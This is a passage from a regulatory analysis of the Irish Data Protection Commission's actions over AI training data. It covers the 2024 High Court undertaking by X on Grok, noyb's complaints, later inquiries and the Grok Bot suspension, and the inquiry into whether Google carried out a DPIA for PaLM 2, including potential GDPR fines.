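Sources differ on when the action began because the DPC appeared in court twice that week. On Tuesday 6 August, it asked Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds for permission to serve its application on X at short notice. She gave permission and agreed that the application was novel, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024). The application came before her on 8 August, with X's lawyers present, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) says it brought the proceedings that day.

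The DPC asked the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of X users' personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system that the company used. X said that it had complied with the GDPR throughout. Its lawyers called the proposed order "draconian" and argued that it would stop X from performing essential platform functions in Europe. In a post on 7 August, the company said that the order was also "overbroad" and singled out X without justification.

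X's objection to the breadth of the wording had some merit, because it could have covered the machine learning that social networks use for routine tasks such as detecting spam. Its complaint about being singled out is weaker, since the DPC had asked Meta to stop two months earlier. X differed mainly in that it had already started training and would not stop.

On 8 August X gave the court an undertaking that would last until the case returned in September. Its counsel said the processing would stop at 10.30 the next morning, The Journal reported. Ms Justice Reynolds said she was satisfied that the application was urgent. She observed that X seemed to accept that its enhanced safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them months after the processing began and not for all users at once. These remarks are the closest to a judicial assessment of X's conduct, but they concern urgency, not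 lawfulness.

X was due to file its opposition papers by 4 September. On that day it made the undertaking permanent instead, the DPC consented, and the judge struck out the case. She made no order against X, as its solicitors, A&L Goodbody, note in *Data protection*. Silicon Republic was therefore wrong to report in its headline that X paused "after court order". Because the case was struck out, the High Court has yet to decide how urgent a case must be under section 134, or how broad an order the DPC can obtain.

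### What the undertaking covers

The undertaking applies to personal data in the public posts of EU and EEA users that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 to train Grok. The dates refer to when X processed the posts, so a post from 2015 is covered if X used it for training in June 2024. The end date was probably the point by which users could opt out, since Reuters described the data as collected before people had the option to withdraw.

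Accounts of what X must do with these data differ slightly. X promised in August to suspend their use. The Irish Times reported that the permanent agreement required X to delete the data, and that X's counsel told the court the company had already done so. In its statement the same day, the DPC said only that X had agreed to keep to the August terms permanently. Neither account mentions an independent check of the deletion.

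An undertaking is stronger than a promise to a regulator, because a company that breaks it is in contempt of court. But this one is narrow and does not stop X from training on public posts that it first processed after 1 August 2024. For those posts, users depend on the opt-out. As the DPC describes it, the undertaking also does not cover what people typed to Grok, even though X's setting allowed training on those conversations too.

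The undertaking is least helpful for models already trained on X's data. At the August hearing, the judge understood from a letter that the data were then being used to train what she thought was Grok 1. Deleting a dataset does not change the weights of a model trained on it, and the published terms do not require anyone to retrain or withdraw a model. Whether an earlier breach would affect a model's later use depends on the tests in Opinion 28/2024.

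There would first have to be a breach, and X did not admit one in its undertaking. When X first agreed to suspend the processing, the DPC said it would continue to examine, with other European regulators, how far the training complied with the GDPR. On 4 September the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024.

### noyb's complaints

noyb thought that the DPC had gone to court over the wrong issue. On 12 August 2024, four days after X gave its first undertaking, the group announced complaints in nine countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. It said that X had taken the data of more than 60 million users without telling them or asking for their consent, Euronews (2024) reported. As it had with Meta, noyb asked the regulators to use the Article 66 urgency procedure.

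noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said that the DPC had not questioned the legality of the training itself at the hearing. In his view, it had concentrated on mitigation measures and X's lack of cooperation, and was acting only "around the edges", according to Neowin. The complaint gave a legal reason for this reading. Mitigation measures matter mainly in the balancing test for legitimate interests. By negotiating over them, noyb argued, the DPC seemed to accept that X could rely on that basis, whereas noyb believed that X needed consent.

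The inference is plausible but slightly overstated. The DPC did tell the court that X's processing of data to train Grok breached the GDPR, according to The Irish Times. It could also negotiate better safeguards without conceding that they would be enough. Its willingness to consider legitimate interests looks more defensible since Opinion 28/2024, in which the EDPB accepted that they can support AI training in principle. Still, Schrems was right that the case left the legality of the training undecided, and the DPC took another eight months to open an inquiry into it.

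noyb also warned that it was unclear what would happen to European data that X had already fed into its systems, Fortune (2024) reported. X's later statement that it had deleted the data answers this for the dataset but not for the models.

Several of noyb's other objections resemble those it made against Meta, including those to the use of special category data and posts from dormant accounts. noyb also objected to X's stated purpose for AI training. The privacy policy allowed training "for the purposes outlined in this policy", which included improving services, security, communication and research. noyb pointed out that this could cover almost anything, from a chatbot to a system for targeting political advertising.

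### The inquiry into Grok's training

On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a statutory inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company responsible for European users' data. The company was called Twitter International Unlimited Company until the end of March, and the court case uses that name. The inquiry concerns the use of personal data in EU and EEA users' publicly accessible posts to train generative AI, in particular the Grok models. The announcement gives no start or end date for the training under examination, so the inquiry can apparently cover posts that the undertaking did not.

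The DPC is examining lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency, among other matters. On lawfulness, X's position is weakest for the period before it offered an opt-out. Its privacy policy had mentioned AI training since September 2023, but under Opinion 28/2024 that mention alone does not mean people could reasonably expect the training. X could argue that people who post publicly on its platform expect strangers to read and reuse what they write, and that from August 2024 they knew about the training and could refuse. The DPC might therefore reach different conclusions for different periods, much as the Cologne court distinguished between older and newer Facebook posts.

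The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 bars a company from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes for which it collected them. Opinion 28/2024 and the DPC's review of Meta's plan did not settle whether AI training is compatible with running a social network, so a decision on X could be the DPC's first formal ruling on that question.

Neither the announcement of the inquiry nor the DPC's annual report for 2025 lists special category data among the inquiry's topics. The DPC may still be examining them, since it says the inquiry covers "a range" of provisions. If it leaves them out, other regulators can object. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the EDPB may require a lead authority to widen an investigation. The DPC lost that case, which it had brought after the EDPB told it to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled special category data.

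The DPC may also have trouble enforcing an order to correct or delete a Grok model, because xAI developed Grok but the inquiry is addressed to X Internet Unlimited Company, which controlled the posts. The DPC could fine that company or issue an order about future use of posts without much difficulty.

By the end of 2025 X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information. There was no public sign of a draft decision by early December 2026, twenty months after the inquiry began. X may go to court before the other regulators see a draft, as Meta did in a different inquiry in December 2025, when it challenged a preliminary draft decision that the DPC had sent it two months earlier. In February 2026 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into X over sexualised images generated with Grok, rather than training on users' posts (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

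### Grok Bot and the commitments of December 2026

In November 2026 the DPC intervened over a different source of training data, X's AI agent Grok Bot. An agent carries out tasks for a user and may come across information about many other people. POLITICO reported that X had used such information to train AI models and had suspended the practice at the DPC's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The DPC called the practice a serious concern, and X confirmed the suspension.

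X agreed to the DPC's request to suspend its use of third parties' data for the time being. The headline of Gerke's article *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* makes this sound like a ban by saying that X "may not" use the data. The 2024 undertaking could not have prevented this use, because it covers only public posts that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The suspension is less secure than the undertaking because X made no promise to a court. EconoTimes does not report whether X will delete the data it has already used or do anything about models trained on it.

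However, X agreed to a kind of request it had refused in 2024. The earlier court case may have led it to agree, though neither side has said so.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced on 4 December that unnamed companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages. The timing makes it plausible that X may have been one of them. But *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) describes training that companies had "planned", whereas X had reportedly already trained on what Grok Bot gathered.

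The DPC's reasoning applies to Grok Bot either way. If someone connects an agent to their email account, the agent can read messages from people who probably do not know about it and have not agreed to anything. An opt-out in the user's settings does little to help these people, because only the user can choose it. The DPC ruled out training on private communications because it would seriously intrude on non-users as well as users, and said it would take further regulatory action where necessary to make sure the companies keep their commitments.

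The DPC was less firm about special category data, such as health records in an app that a user connects to an agent. Companies may not train on these data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", according to the statement, but the DPC did not explain what full compliance would involve. Several companies have committed not to use the data, and the DPC is still in talks on the issue. X and Meta are still waiting to learn what full compliance would involve for public posts, which often reveal people's health, religion or politics.

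## Google: the inquiry into the PaLM 2 risk assessment

On 12 September 2024, eight days after the case against X ended, the DPC opened an inquiry into Google. It is examining whether Google Ireland Limited met "any obligations that it may have had" to carry out a DPIA before processing EU and EEA residents' personal data to develop PaLM 2 (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google unveiled PaLM 2, a language model, in May 2023.

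Google replied that it took its GDPR obligations seriously and would work constructively with the DPC (Meyer, 2024, *Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy*). Google did not say in its statement whether it had carried out a DPIA.

The DPC has to decide whether the law required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for PaLM 2, whether Google completed one before the processing began, and whether it was adequate. In announcing the inquiry, the DPC referred to obligations that Google "may have had", which leaves open whether a DPIA was required at all. Google could argue that the training was not risky enough to need one, or that any duty fell on its American parent company if the parent decided how to train the model.

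### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technologies. A DPIA is always required for large-scale processing of special category data or criminal records, large-scale monitoring of public places, and automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. National regulators publish lists of other processing that needs one. The DPC's list includes large-scale use of personal data for a new purpose, and obtaining data indirectly without meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements. Training a model on scraped web pages could fall into either category.

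The assessment must contain at least:

- a description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the company relies on;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to people;
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

Many companies carry out DPIAs routinely. Irish supermarket and convenience store companies told the DPC in a 2025 review that they had carried out 215 in three years, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025*. Companies do not generally have to publish their DPIAs or send them to the regulator, so outsiders often cannot tell whether one exists.

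If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator under Article 36, as X did over Grok. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that deadline by six weeks. It may also use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing. A company that skips the DPIA is unlikely to consult the regulator, which may then lose its chance to intervene early.

### Whether PaLM 2 needed a DPIA

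"High risk" is vague, so in 2017 the EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines, known as WP248, with nine criteria for identifying it. Processing that meets two of them usually needs a DPIA. A company that decides against one should record its reasons.

Google's *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) is the best public evidence on the training data. According to the report, Google trained the model on web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversational data, after removing duplicates and "sensitive" personally identifiable information. The table applies the nine criteria to what Google disclosed.

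| WP248 criterion | What is known about PaLM 2's training | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Google describes training a model to predict text, not to rate individuals | Probably not |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Training makes no decisions about individuals | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Google used web text, but apparently not to observe particular people | Probably not |
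| Sensitive or highly personal data | Google removed some, but did not disclose how much its filters missed | Probably |
| Large scale | The dataset was much larger than the 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words) used for the first PaLM. The number of people in it is undisclosed | Yes |
| Matching or combining datasets | Google combined several kinds of source, but did not name the websites or other collections | Probably, if people would not have expected it |
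| Vulnerable people, including children | Google did not disclose how much of the text was by or about children | Probably |
| Innovative technology | Large language models were new to most of the public in 2023 | Yes |
| Preventing people from using a right or service | Training does not deny anyone a service, but it is hard to erase a person's data from a trained model | Arguable |

Google very likely needed a DPIA, because two criteria are clearly met and three more probably are. It would not have needed one if the dataset contained no personal data, but its report makes that implausible. Google said it had removed sensitive identifying information, which suggests that it found some and left other kinds in.

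"Conversational data" is the least informative entry in Google's description of PaLM 2's training data. For the first PaLM, in 2022, Google disclosed that half of the training tokens came from social media conversations, but it gave no such breakdown for PaLM 2. If the share was similar, Google's dataset had more in common with those of Meta and X than the inquiry's focus on a risk assessment suggests.

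### Timing and adequacy

Meyer described the question as whether Google carried out an assessment before deploying PaLM 2. The DPC's deadline is earlier, before Google processed the data to develop the model, so an assessment that Google wrote for a product launch would have come too late.

In June 2023 Politico reported that Google had postponed the EU launch of Bard, its PaLM 2 chatbot at the time. The DPC said then that it had not seen a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), so it had been asking about Google's paperwork for more than a year before it opened the inquiry. Google may have had a DPIA that the DPC had not seen, and an assessment of Bard would not necessarily have covered the development of PaLM 2.

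The exact deadline for the DPIA is also debatable, because Google had been copying web pages for its search engine for decades before it trained a language model on them. The DPC could hold that Google needed the DPIA before it selected pages for the training set, or only before training started. Article 35 also lets a company cover similar processing operations with a single assessment, so Google might rely on one it wrote for an earlier model. The DPC would then have to decide whether PaLM 2, with its larger and more multilingual dataset, was similar enough to that model.

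Even if Google completed a DPIA in time, the DPC can still find it inadequate. In June 2025, in a case about facial images collected for a public services card, the DPC found that the DPIA of Ireland's Department of Social Protection lacked details the GDPR requires on necessity, proportionality and risk. The department has appealed.

### The maximum fines

Meyer mentioned fines of up to 4% of global annual revenue. Article 83(5) sets that ceiling for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, such as processing without a legal basis. Failing to carry out a proper DPIA falls under Article 83(4), where the ceiling is 2%.

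Both percentages apply to the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group in the financial year before the decision. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, which gives these limits for a decision in 2026:

| Breach | Maximum fine | For Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| No DPIA, or an inadequate one | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher | About $8 billion |
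| No valid legal basis | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | About $16 billion |

Any fine could be well below these ceilings. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). The DPC made eight findings of infringement (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026), including breaches of the lawfulness and transparency rules, to which the higher ceiling applies. The fine still came to only about 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. A fine for a single missing document would probably be smaller.

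Google might not pay the location fine for years. It challenged the fine in November 2026, and the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. By September 2026, the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026).

### What a narrow inquiry can achieve

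The narrow scope makes the case easier to prove. A DPIA is a dated document, and if the law required one and Google cannot produce it, the DPC can find a breach without weighing Google's interests against those of everyone whose writing is in the dataset. The DPC may well have to weigh such interests in the broader Grok inquiry.

However, a finding against Google would not settle whether it had a legal basis for the training. A missing DPIA probably does not in itself make the training unlawful. In *UZ v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a controller's failure to keep proper records of its processing, or to agree responsibilities with a joint controller, does not make the processing unlawful or entitle people to have their data erased. The Court did not consider DPIAs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to them. If so, the DPC would need more than a breach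 of Article 35 to justify ordering Google to erase a model.

In the public services card case, by contrast, the DPC examined the legal basis as well as the DPIA and found both inadequate. It ordered the department to stop processing the facial data within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis, so a better DPIA alone would not have been enough to lift the order.

Meyer called the Google inquiry "relatively beige" because PaLM 2 was already out of date and it was unclear what, if anything, Google would have to stop doing. Google had introduced PaLM 2's successor, Gemini, in December 2023, but Newsday reported in September 2024 that Google still used PaLM 2 for services such as summarising emails. Google said at PaLM 2's launch that the model powered more than 25 products and features, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC probes Google's AI model over personal data collection*.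 An order could therefore have affected some products when the inquiry opened, but it is likely to affect few, if any, by the time the inquiry ends. The announcement does not mention Gemini.

A decision would still be a useful precedent for Gemini and other companies' models. Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse DPIAs, so developers have no common EU ruling on whether training a language model requires one, when they must finish it, or how much detail it needs about the people in a dataset of web text. The DPC might also come close to addressing whether the processing was lawful, since an adequate DPIA must explain why it was necessary and proportionate.

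### Whether the EDPB could widen the inquiry

Other regulators may think the DPC's inquiry was too narrow. The General Court's judgment of 29 January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*, which the DPC lost, gives them a way to act on that view.

The dispute began with complaints about advertising on Meta's platforms, filed in 2018 by people in Belgium, Germany and Austria. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC's challenge to EDPB powers dismissed* (2025), the DPC asked the court to annul the EDPB's December 2022 order that it investigate special category data. The DPC argued that the Board may settle disputes about what a lead authority has investigated, but cannot order that authority to investigate something else.

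The General Court disagreed, holding that a concerned authority's "relevant and reasoned objection" may be about the scope of an investigation as well as its conclusions. When the Board rules on such an objection, it can direct the lead authority to widen its analysis, investigate further if necessary, and submit another draft decision. In *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald called the judgment potentially significant for any organisation under investigation by its lead authority. The DPC does not seem to have appealed. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists the proceedings as concluded and mentions no appeal, though it mentions appeals in several other cases.

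If the DPC circulated a draft that dealt only with Google's DPIA, another regulator could therefore object that it should also have examined the legal basis. But this process would be slow, because the wider investigation would begin only after the DPC had circulated the draft and the Board had ruled. The objection might also be harder to win than in the Meta cases, which started from complaints. The DPC opened the Google inquiry on its own initiative, as Mason Hayes & Curran note, so there is no complaint that it could have failed to address fully.

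Google might also challenge such an order in court. In a case brought by WhatsApp, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in February 2026 that a binding decision of the EDPB can be challenged in the EU courts. It is less certain that Google could challenge an order that only required the DPC to investigate further, because it would not yet include a finding that Google had done anything wrong.

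### Where the inquiry stands

The DPC had published neither a draft nor a final decision on PaLM 2 by early December 2026, almost 27 months after it opened the inquiry. Its *Annual Report 2025* does not list the case among the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage that year, though it does list the Grok inquiry, which began seven months after the PaLM 2 inquiry.

*How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (Irish Times, February 2026) reported that inquiries into aspects of Google were continuing, but did not name PaLM 2. It could have been referring to other cases, since the location inquiry was still open then. *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says* (Newman, 2025) reported that the DPC was also investigating Google's advertising data. The DPC has not announced that it has dropped the PaLM 2 inquiry, so it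 is presumably still open. DPC inquiries can take years, and the location inquiry took more than six.
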